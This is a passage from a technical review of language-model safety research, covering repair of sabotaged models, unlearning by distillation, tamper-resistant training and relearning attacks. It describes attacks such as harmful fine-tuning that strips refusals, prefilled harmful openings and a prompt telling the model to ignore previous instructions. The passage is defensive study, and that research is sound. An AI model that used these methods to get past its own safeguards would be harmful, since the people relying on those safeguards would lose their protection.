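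When the attack and the repair both used the model's normal chat format, ROPD reduced the attack success rate on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) from 62.1% to 2.4%. The share of correct database queries rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.6%. Results for Qwen and Gemma models were similar, with attack success rates of 7.9% and 5.3% after repair. For Llama, 1,500 training examples and about 15 minutes were enough for the repair.

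Guo and colleagues then changed the teachers to find out what each contributed. In this test, they attacked and repaired Llama in a minimal plain-text format. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct queries, plain text | ASR, plain text | ASR, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never attacked | 0 | 18.6 | 1.7 |
| Attacked, not repaired | 60.3 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| Safety and task teachers | 60.7 | 20.1 | 2.4 |
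| Safety teacher and clean task teacher | 69.2 | 25.3 | 2.4 |
| Safety teacher only | 56.3 | 23.0 | 1.9 |

The safety teacher accounts for nearly all of the fall in attack success rate. The task teacher matters less than expected, since the student still wrote 56.3% of queries correctly without it, presumably because it already had the skill at the start. Using the clean task teacher, which was trained only on database tasks, led to the best queries. But it needs an extra training run and attack-free data, which a victim may not have.

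The repaired students were about as safe as the original model in each prompt format. Guo and colleagues also tested what happens when a user changes the format after the repair. A student repaired in chat format complied with 2.4% of harmful requests in that format and 19.7% in plain text. They treat this increase as a limit of the repair, but the original model, which was the student's teacher, complied with 18.6% in plain text, so the student had mostly copied its teacher's weakness.

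A mismatch between the formats used for attack and repair is a more serious problem. When the attacker used the chat format and the defender repaired the model in plain text, the attack success rate in chat format was still 26.0% after training on 6,500 examples, compared with 1.7% for the original model. The defender normally does not know which format the attacker used. Guo and colleagues tested their repaired models with different prompts but not with further fine-tuning, so it is unknown how long the repair would last.

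### A prompted teacher: DUET

If no separate safe model exists, a prompt can make the existing model act as one. DUET (Distilled Unlearning from an Efficient Teacher) is a form of prompt distillation in which the teacher is the model itself, instructed to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter.

Unlike the usual form, DUET trains the student to match the teacher's raw logits rather than its probabilities, and only for the first token of the answer. The loss covers the 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits. Zhong and colleagues apply the same loss to general questions, assuming that the instruction barely changes the teacher's answers to them. The objective therefore needs no second term or $\lambda$. The training set had 100 questions about the books and 100 on other subjects, and included none of the answers the model was supposed to lose.

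Zhong and colleagues tested whether the refusals depended on the instruction by adding a "reverse prompt" that told the model to ignore any previous instructions. The table shows overlap with the correct answers, except for MMLU, which is in percent.

| Model | Harry Potter | Harry Potter, reverse prompt | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 40.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Teacher (original with instruction) | 4.5 | 37.6 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
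| DUET student | 6.0 | 7.3 | 78.3 | 61.5 |

The student nearly matched its teacher and, unlike the teacher, kept refusing under the reverse prompt. This shows that the refusals no longer depend on an instruction in the input, but it is weak evidence that the student lost the knowledge, because its input contained no instruction for the reverse prompt to cancel.

A harder test presented the questions as academic research or as help with fan fiction, with ten attempts at each. The DUET student revealed the answer 35.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the four methods tested, though the others were close at 37.5% to 43.9%. Training only the first token may be part of the reason, since a prompt that gets the model past its usual opening could lead it back to its old answers. But the evidence on training more tokens is mixed. When Zhong and colleagues trained on the whole answer at the same learning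 rate, the student didn't forget any more than before, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 55.9%.

Copying the teacher's logits worked much better than training on written refusals, which left the Harry Potter score at 37.8. Training on only the first token of those refusals did no better (39.0), so the advantage seems to come from the information in the logits.

DUET doesn't remove the trade-off that $\lambda$ controls in other methods. The learning rate controls it instead:

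- At $1 \times 10^{-6}$ the student scored 24.8 on Harry Potter and 82.8 on general questions.
- At $3 \times 10^{-6}$ the scores were 6.1 and 76.3.
- At $7 \times 10^{-6}$ they were 2.8 and 52.8.

It is also unclear how much the shared loss helps. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary KL term on the general questions, the Harry Potter score was 6.2 in one experiment and 30.3 in another, and they do not explain the difference.

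Another way to protect general ability is to restrict the loss to a few tokens. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations, which caused it to refuse all requests, even harmless ones. They found the 50 tokens that this change favoured most consistently. The student wrote its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and a reverse KL loss compared it with the teacher on those 50 tokens only. They used no desired set. Average ASR over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and its general scores did not fall. For Llama 3 (8 billion), average ASR fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

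### Simulating a later attack

The objectives so far shape the model as it is on the day of release. Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare it for harmful fine-tuning afterwards, by simulating such an attack during training and penalising what the attacker would get:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, P(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; F)$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well. $\theta'$ are the weights after a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning, and $P$ penalises the model with those weights, for example for failing to refuse.

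Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and found this form in seven of them. Most of the others do one of three things:

- They train the model to stay safe under any small change to its weights or activations.
- They scramble the activations that harmful answers depend on, as RMU does.
- They tie harmful and useful behaviour together, so that learning the first damages the second.

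The best-known defence with a simulated attack is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It runs a new simulated attack for every training step, which makes long attacks too expensive to simulate. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. One round goes like this:

1. Copy the current model, with weights $\theta$, and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
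2. Subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference, $\delta$, is the "attack vector".
3. Return to $\theta$ and train for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful prompts, keeping $\delta$ fixed, with the loss

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The first term makes the model give safe answers even after someone adds the attack vector to its weights, and the second makes it give safe answers without the vector. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and ran 15 rounds, each with a new attack vector.

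Their mathematical argument concerns how well a simulated attack stands in for a real one. The developer would like to know how each update affects the model's safety after the real attack, but can calculate only its effect after the simulated attack. Let the simulated attack last $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the real one $T_{\text{test}}$, with $T_{\text{train}} \le T_{\text{test}}$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error is at most about

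$$\eta\,\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulated attack makes the bound smaller. If the simulated and real attacks both last $T$ steps, reusing $\delta$ for $k$ training steps adds only about $\eta^2 M_- M_+ T k$, which is tiny when $\eta$ is small. Both results assume that the attacker uses the same data as the simulation.

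The main test used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and no earlier safety training. After applying each defence, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, in percent, after fine-tuning with harmful examples from each of three sources. PATCHER's simulated attacks used other examples from the first source, BeaverTails.

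| Training before the attack | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers only | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER did far better than the other defences when the attack resembled its simulations. On Toxic-DPO it was hardly better than training on safe answers alone, which is consistent with the assumption about the attacker's data. The three older defences, Vaccine, Booster and TAR, mostly did worse than this baseline, although the researchers tested them on a small model in their own set-up.

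Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as the attacks were lengthened to 300 steps, and more slowly after that. Replacing the attack vector every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%, but required more computation. With $\alpha = 1$, training could become unstable and leave the model incoherent. The standard version took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, and its protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

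### Independent tests of tamper resistance

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of their fifteen defences by letting the attacker train for longer. They applied each defence to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. All 72 defended runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

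The best result came from a defence called VAA, which kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But that model was less capable even before the attack, averaging 0.43 on general tests compared with 0.66 for the undefended version. CTRAP is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, but it failed to do so. In one run, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. The study did not include PATCHER, which appeared a month later.

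*TamperBench* tested a wider range of attacks, running nine kinds on 21 models. These included five defended versions of Llama 3, one of them trained with TAR, whose weights the defences' developers had released. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same kind of scale. The paper also cites a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred.

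Some of the most promising recent results come from changing pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous material from the pretraining data and reported that the resulting models resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with a reversed loss like GradDiff's, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It removed the fifth of the data most related to medicine and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made some of the removed text less probable.

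They then measured how much medical text an attacker would have to train each model on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, the model with filtering and RMU after pretraining needed 0.15 million, and the DETER model needed 2.09 million. DETER required 3 times as many tokens as filtering alone at 113 million parameters and 20 times as many at 1 billion. The reversed loss that badly damaged the finished Llama model did little harm to general performance here, perhaps because the ordinary training steps in between repaired the damage.

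But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data, so an attacker with suitable data could easily train on that many. The method also has to begin during pretraining, so anyone who starts from a finished model can't use it.

### Wrong labels, shared knowledge and hidden abilities

All of these methods rely on someone sorting the data correctly. *The WMDP Benchmark* warns that a badly specified undesired set removes too little or too much. In ROPD, the task teacher is the sabotaged model, so if a harmful prompt ends up among the database tasks, the loss trains the student to keep complying with it.

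Some knowledge also belongs in both sets. An explanation of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that methods that raise the loss on undesired text work best when the two sets pull the weights in clearly different directions, which is least likely for closely related subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia text as the desired set than with harmless text on the same subjects, which tended to teach the model the removed material again. The paper did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because the benefit might not outweigh the loss of general ability.

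In the experiments above, this overlap harmed desired capabilities in different ways. DETER made its largest model worse at biology as well as medicine, and by more than filtering alone did. When Zhong and colleagues applied DUET to cybersecurity, they instructed the teacher to refuse every question on computer security, so a student that copied it perfectly would also refuse to help someone defend a network.

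Finally, a loss on the outputs does not determine what remains in the weights. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), deleting one unit from a network that recognises handwritten digits reduced its accuracy on 3s to zero, but did not change its scores on three tests of what information about 3s it retained.

The incompetent teacher has the same weakness. In *RULER* (2026), a version of the method passed every check of the student's outputs. But when *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested it on ten classes of images, a relearning attack restored accuracy to between 70% and 98% on classes where it had been at or near zero. Lee and colleagues also restored the removed abilities with a little fine-tuning after each of GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU.

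## Copying outputs into old weights and into fresh weights

Fine-tuning quickly restored the abilities that GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU had removed. One possible reason is that these methods train the model toward the wrong outputs. To remove Korean, for example, MaxEnt trains a model to give every token the same probability on Korean text, but a model that never learned Korean does not do this. A more realistic target might therefore remove the ability more thoroughly. Lee and colleagues tested this with the best possible target, the outputs of an oracle trained from scratch without the undesired data.

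### Matching an oracle

The experiment had two settings. In the first, English was the desired ability and Korean was the undesired one. A reference model with 100 million parameters was trained on about a billion tokens of each, and an oracle with the same architecture was trained on the English alone. In the second, the models had 300 million parameters and learned arithmetic from equations and short word problems, mixed with English text. Addition and subtraction were desired, while multiplication and division were undesired. The oracle got extra English text in place of the undesired problems.

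Lee and colleagues then distilled each oracle into two students, one starting as a copy of the reference model, which already had both abilities, and the other starting from random weights. Both students learned from the same data with the same forward KL loss. The data included Korean text (or multiplication and division problems), on which the loss trained the students to match the oracle's poor predictions. By the end, both students' divergence from the oracle was close to zero.

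The 500-step relearning attack then trained the models on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic, at ten learning rates. The student with old weights quickly regained the undesired ability, while the student with fresh weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. This gap appeared at every learning rate.

The two students differed only in their starting weights, so those weights must explain the gap. As Lee and colleagues put it, training can change a model's behaviour drastically and leave its underlying capabilities intact. The experiment also shows that a better target would not be enough, because this target was already perfect. Testing only outputs can miss the difference, since the two students would have looked the same on text like the training data.

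The fresh student still learned the undesired material under attack, at the speed of a beginner, and in arithmetic even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy. The two experiments were small, and the students made only a single short pass through the distillation data, so the results don't prove that fine-tuning can never remove an ability. Korean also made up half of the reference model's pretraining data, whereas a handful of facts about one pathogen would be a much smaller part of a model and might be easier or harder to remove. The match was an average over English and Korean text or over arithmetic problems, so the students could still have differed on rare inputs.

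### Suppressed and absent abilities

These results give a working distinction between suppressed and absent abilities. An ability the model does not show is suppressed if the model relearns it faster than an oracle would, and absent for practical purposes if it does not. The distinction depends on the attack used, because a better attack might reveal a difference between two models that a weaker one would miss.

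Researchers can sometimes detect suppression without retraining the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) converted a model's intermediate activations into word probabilities and compared the probability of the right answer to a question with that of a randomly chosen wrong answer. A model with no knowledge of the answer should rank the right one higher half the time. After one standard unlearning method, the model did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A score that far below chance means the network is using information about which answer is right. The paper's own method brought the score back to chance, and the resulting model also resisted retraining better. But a score at chance is weaker evidence of erasure than a score far below chance is of suppression, since the knowledge could be stored somewhere the test doesn't measure.

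How badly a model performs on the undesired data is a poor guide to how long the removal will last. Glarou and Jaggi found an example while developing DETER, which alternates ordinary pretraining steps with steps that make medical text less probable. An optimiser, the program that updates the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients. The researchers compared sharing one set of averages across both kinds of step with keeping a separate set for each. The table shows how much each setup raised the model's loss on medical papers, and how much medical text an attacker then needed to undo the removal, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone.

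| Model and optimiser | Averages | Rise in medical loss | Text needed by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, Muon | Separate | 0.47 | 1.66× |
| 113 million, Muon | Shared | 10.99 | 1.62× |
| 113 million, AdamW | Separate | 0.75 | 1.93× |
| 113 million, AdamW | Shared | 13.83 | 1.79× |
| 224 million, AdamW | Separate | 8.11 | 3.35× |
| 224 million, AdamW | Shared | 25.23 | 2.47× |

In every pair, the model with much higher loss on medicine before the attack was slightly easier to retrain. Nearly all of its extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. Each row comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the small differences in the last column may be noise, but the large differences in the third column clearly gave no extra protection.

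### Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights

Oracle matching is no use as a practical method, because anyone who has an oracle can simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model, which is cheap to make. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps:

1. Apply GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the reference model until it no longer shows the undesired ability.
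2. Distil the result into a randomly initialised student of the same architecture, with forward KL on the original pretraining data.

The first step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The second uses the rest of the data without labels, because the teacher's probabilities already reflect what the student should and should not learn. The second step also takes much more compute, since the student trained for as many training steps as the original model.

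The three methods produced very different teachers. The next table shows the range of results over eight learning rates in the language setting. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Teacher | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| GradDiff | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.6 to 35.1 |
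| MaxEnt | 4.94 to 4.99 | 11.3 to 12.4 |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.3 to 11.3 |

These models used a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would give a loss of about 12.5. MaxEnt came close to that, as it is designed to. GradDiff's loss was far higher, so high that the model gave the correct Korean token a probability of less than one in a trillion. RMU damaged English most and Korean least.

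Before distillation, all three models relearned the undesired ability quickly. The students distilled from them relearned it much more slowly in both settings, some almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the student relearned more slowly than its teacher but clearly faster than the students of the other two methods.

Lee and colleagues think the quality of the teacher explains this. The RMU teacher answered 62% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, and the reference model scored about 87% on both. A teacher that still solves some multiplication problems passes on usable information about how to do them. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison alone can't confirm it because RMU and MaxEnt differ in more than quality.

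Getting a good teacher also requires choosing the learning rate carefully. In the arithmetic experiments with GradDiff, raising the learning rate from 7×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁶ cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 83% to 1.5%, but at 3×10⁻⁵ accuracy was 28%.

A teacher can also pass on an ability that it never shows. In a preliminary trial with models trained on simple children's stories, the team removed a small teacher's ability to write about trees, then distilled the teacher into a fresh student. A relearning attack still quickly restored the ability in the student. The teacher's most likely words were presumably harmless, but its probabilities for other words could have carried information about trees, as a teacher's probabilities did about 3s in Hinton's experiment.

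For the same reason, filtering the distillation text without changing the teacher may not be enough. Suppose a company has laboratories in Oslo and Turin, and only the one in Turin is secret. A developer deletes every sentence that mentions Turin. After the words "The company has a laboratory in", a teacher that has learned both facts will still give a high probability to both "Oslo" and "Turin", and the student will learn both. In the team's tests, this kind of filtering failed on the children's stories but worked for English and Korean, which rarely appear in the same context.

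Other researchers have questioned whether the unlearning step adds much. They argue that an RMU model behaves roughly like a filter, producing noise when a text looks dangerous and otherwise predicting as before. If so, a developer could instead train a small classifier on the same few labelled examples and use it to skip dangerous text during distillation. The team replied that an unlearned model's probabilities on harmless text probably differ from the original's in small but important ways. Nobody in the exchange had run the comparison. The team also argued that filtering requires a developer to predict which data will produce a dangerous ability, while unlearning starts from an ability that a finished model has already shown.

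### UNDO: damaging the old weights

Starting from random weights throws away everything the original model learned. Lee and colleagues also tried something in between, which they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Each weight changes according to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

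Here $\theta$ is the old weight and $N$ is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Take an old weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the values the researchers used when comparing UNDO with other methods:

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212$$

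Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight rather than from adding noise, which fits the results. Changing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 made little difference to robustness, while raising $\alpha$ improved it consistently, and shrinking alone ($\beta = 0$) also worked. With $\alpha = 0$ the student keeps its old weights, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 it starts from scratch, so UNDO covers the whole range between ordinary unlearning and Unlearn-and-Distill.

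The repair continued until the student recovered at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the desired data, or until it had gone through the pretraining data once. The researchers then attacked the student and scored its robustness as

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{UNDO}}}{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where each $A$ is how well that model does on the undesired data once the attack is over. Suppose the attack raises multiplication accuracy to 90% in the unlearned model, 50% in the oracle and 70% in the UNDO student. The score is then $(90-70)/(90-50) = 0.5$. A score of 0 means that the damage and repair added no protection, and a score of 1 means that the student resisted as well as a model that had never seen the undesired data. The score says nothing about how much protection that is in absolute terms.

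In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, the improvement was meaningful only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the data. The compute figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, so the real reduction in compute is probably smaller.

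UNDO also resisted relearning better than the other methods in both settings. Lee and colleagues compared it with GradDiff, MaxEnt and several methods designed to resist relearning. These included SAM, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the outputs, and RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations that undesired data produce. Most of the methods did well before the relearning attack. The others had lost much of their advantage after 40 steps of relearning and more after 500, while UNDO stayed closest to data filtering.

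Whether that is worth the compute depends on the alternative. Sceptics noted that half of the robustness takes around 30% of the compute for retraining, when one might have hoped for nearly all of it at 1%. A developer willing to use half the compute of retraining might prefer to run a full distillation and get more protection. But many developers already distil their large models into smaller ones, and for them the extra compute goes mainly to the unlearning step. A run with a low $\alpha$ could also be a trial that uses less compute before a full run. Several people have suggested adding noise only to the weights that matter most for the undesired ability, which might take much less compute, but Lee and colleagues damaged the whole network evenly.

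### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma

Korean and multiplication are convenient stand-ins because it is easy to tell which data teach them. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

The researchers had trouble at the first step. The benchmark provides dangerous and harmless texts for unlearning, but the two biology sets apparently differ in many ways besides danger. The researchers suspected that a model could reach a low loss by telling the sets apart on some irrelevant feature and still answer the test questions. So they had another model write short questions and answers from each set, so that the new sets would differ mainly in content.

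They applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$ after unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU. They attacked the result with different mixtures of data, text lengths and learning rates, and reported the most successful attack on each model. One type of attack shrank the model's weights slightly before fine-tuning, and RepNoise was much more vulnerable to it than to the others. A defence that does well against one attack can therefore fail against a slightly different one.

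UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant in biology and in cybersecurity. But the students scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. With that loss taken into account, UNDO had no clear advantage over SAM and RepNoise, though it had a large one in the small experiments.

The researchers blame a shortage of training. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and the repair used 300 million, or 0.015% of that. They did not have Google's data either, so they used web pages, Wikipedia and chat data instead. Heavier damage, which had worked best in the small models, was more than this much training could repair:

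| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last figure is no better than guessing. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models needed about 35% of their pretraining data for the repair in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic. If the same proportions held for Gemma, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used. A large developer could afford that. Until someone tries it, the figures are consistent with both the explanation and the possibility that dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from general knowledge than Korean is from English.

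### Whether removal requires damage

The paper's first author has since become more pessimistic. He argues that training produces weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many abilities at once instead of storing each one separately. Unlearning that uses little compute barely changes these weights, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect what is already there. On this view, it may be impossible for any method to remove an ability robustly from a finished model without using a lot of compute. Either the model must never learn the ability, or someone must damage the network enough to destroy the underlying structure, which takes more compute the more structure there is to rebuild. He thinks this much damage is necessary but not sufficient, since the ability can survive it or return during the repair. He also accepts that suppression may be good enough where the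 likely attacker is weak.

Pretraining results support the first half of this argument, that it is safer for a model never to learn the ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on medical text, the undesired subject. At the largest size, undoing the filtering of whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing the filtering of individual medical tokens took 13 times as many as undoing RMU. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as models grew. After RMU, the loss on medical text fell steeply almost as soon as the attack began, as one would expect if the model still had the knowledge.

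One of the sceptics had suggested using losses like GradDiff's during pretraining, and DETER does this. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six alternatives to the reversed loss in their smallest model. One was MaxEnt, and another distilled medical predictions from an even smaller model trained on filtered data, similar to the oracle in the experiments above. The reversed loss gave the best balance between resistance and general performance. So a realistic teacher for the undesired data gave no advantage over the reversed loss, perhaps because the ordinary training steps already taught the model what to predict on other data.

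The timing of DETER's steps fits less well with the idea that a model must never start learning. At 521 million parameters, an attacker needed 13.5 times as much text as after filtering alone if the reversed steps ran throughout pretraining. If the steps began 60% of the way through, the attacker needed 16 times as much. However, the late start harmed biology performance more, and in both cases filtering had kept most medical text out of the training data from the beginning.

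Developers can also train a model so that a subject is easy to remove later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this with Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves some parameters for the undesired subject and lets labelled examples of that subject update only those parameters. The developer can then disable the reserved parameters. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less harm to other subjects than filtering out biology articles, either alone or along with articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

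The method also worked well despite labelling errors. In a test with stories in two languages, examples of the undesired language that labelling had missed still changed mostly the reserved parameters. Once those parameters start to specialise in a subject, further examples of it apparently change mostly the same parameters. But developers have to decide what they may want to remove before training, and they can't use the method on an existing model.

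The claim that removal requires damage is more doubtful, because *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports almost the opposite. It describes 50 unlearning runs on WMDP questions, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Unlearning that happened while general performance was still intact survived the attack, but the attack usually reversed any that happened after the model's loss on desired data first rose by more than 0.1%.

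The two findings may be compatible because they concern different kinds of damage. If an unlearning method disrupts machinery that the model needs for everything, almost any later training will repair that machinery and restore the undesired ability with it. UNDO also disrupts this machinery, but repairs it before release using a teacher that does not show the ability. This leaves little for an attacker to repair with a little training. Still, if small, precise changes can remove knowledge permanently, global damage is not the only way to remove it.

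The limits of precise changes are still uncertain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that attackers could still recover knowledge after CIR alone. It added a method that targets minor components of the model's internal representations, the directions that account for little of the variation in them. This reduced the accuracy that attackers recovered on three sets of questions, including WMDP's biology and cyber sets, while MMLU scores stayed about the same. These results improve on other removal methods, but to meet Lee and colleagues' standard, the models would also have to relearn as slowly as an oracle.

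Shang and colleagues nearly repeated the oracle-matching experiment on a larger scale. Their teacher was the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. Their student was Zephyr-7B, an existing chat model that still had dangerous biological knowledge, so they were copying into old weights. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they used on-policy distillation and added a separate loss to preserve general ability. They compared the student with a version of Zephyr treated with RMU, then fine-tuned all the models on school mathematics. The table gives, in percent, accuracy on WMDP biology questions (lower is better) and the average on four general tests before fine-tuning.

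| Model | Biology before | Biology after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6 | 25.2 | 42.2 |
| Zephyr after RMU | 28.1 | 36.3 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr after distillation | 31.3 | 32.0 | 51.4 |

RMU removed more at first but lost much of the effect within one pass over the mathematics data. The distilled student kept nearly all of its effect even after several passes, but it had lost more general ability, especially in mathematics, where it scored 17.9% before fine-tuning, compared with 32.5% for the RMU model.

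This can be consistent with the oracle-matching result, in which models with old weights quickly regained the undesired ability, because the two experiments used different fine-tuning data. Lee and colleagues trained their models directly on the undesired data, which gives a suppressed ability a much better chance to return than training on mathematics problems, which contain no biology. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that Zephyr's old weights still hold some of the biology knowledge and that a relearning attack on biology text would recover it faster than the same attack on the filtered teacher. Shang and colleagues did not run that attack on the biology student, so their experiment shows that the removal can survive harmless fine-tuning but does not show whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed.

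## Whether copied safety survives ordinary fine-tuning

The biology student model came from a side experiment. In their main experiment, Shang and colleagues distilled refusals, which are easier to lose. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals even in undistilled models.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples, at a cost of less than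 $0.20, raised GPT-3.5's share to 88.8%.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Safety training can succeed by making a model likely to open with a refusal, while changing little after the opening. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The KL divergence between the two models was also much larger on the first few tokens of a harmful answer than on later ones.

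Standard training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no penalty for what it would have written after a different opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. Training the model on 256 harmful requests, paired with answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, cut this rate to 2.8%. The retrained model also kept more of its safety through harmless fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning still broke it.

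Newer training methods can have more effect on the later tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Training in stages suppressed tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, give the most detailed recent account of the collapse. They gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) extra safety training until the models complied with none of the harmful requests in the 2023 benchmark. They then trained all the weights for five passes on just 100 Alpaca examples. ASR rose to 85.7% for a Llama model with 256 extra safety examples and to 59.6% for one with 10,000. The Qwen models reached 72.4% and 67.5%. This training was fairly rough, since it also lowered the standard Llama model's MMLU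 accuracy from 68.6% to 55.0%.

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety on a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The attack success rate still rose to between 52.7% and 54.6% in the three Llama versions, though random examples raised it further, to between 63.4% and 83.0%.

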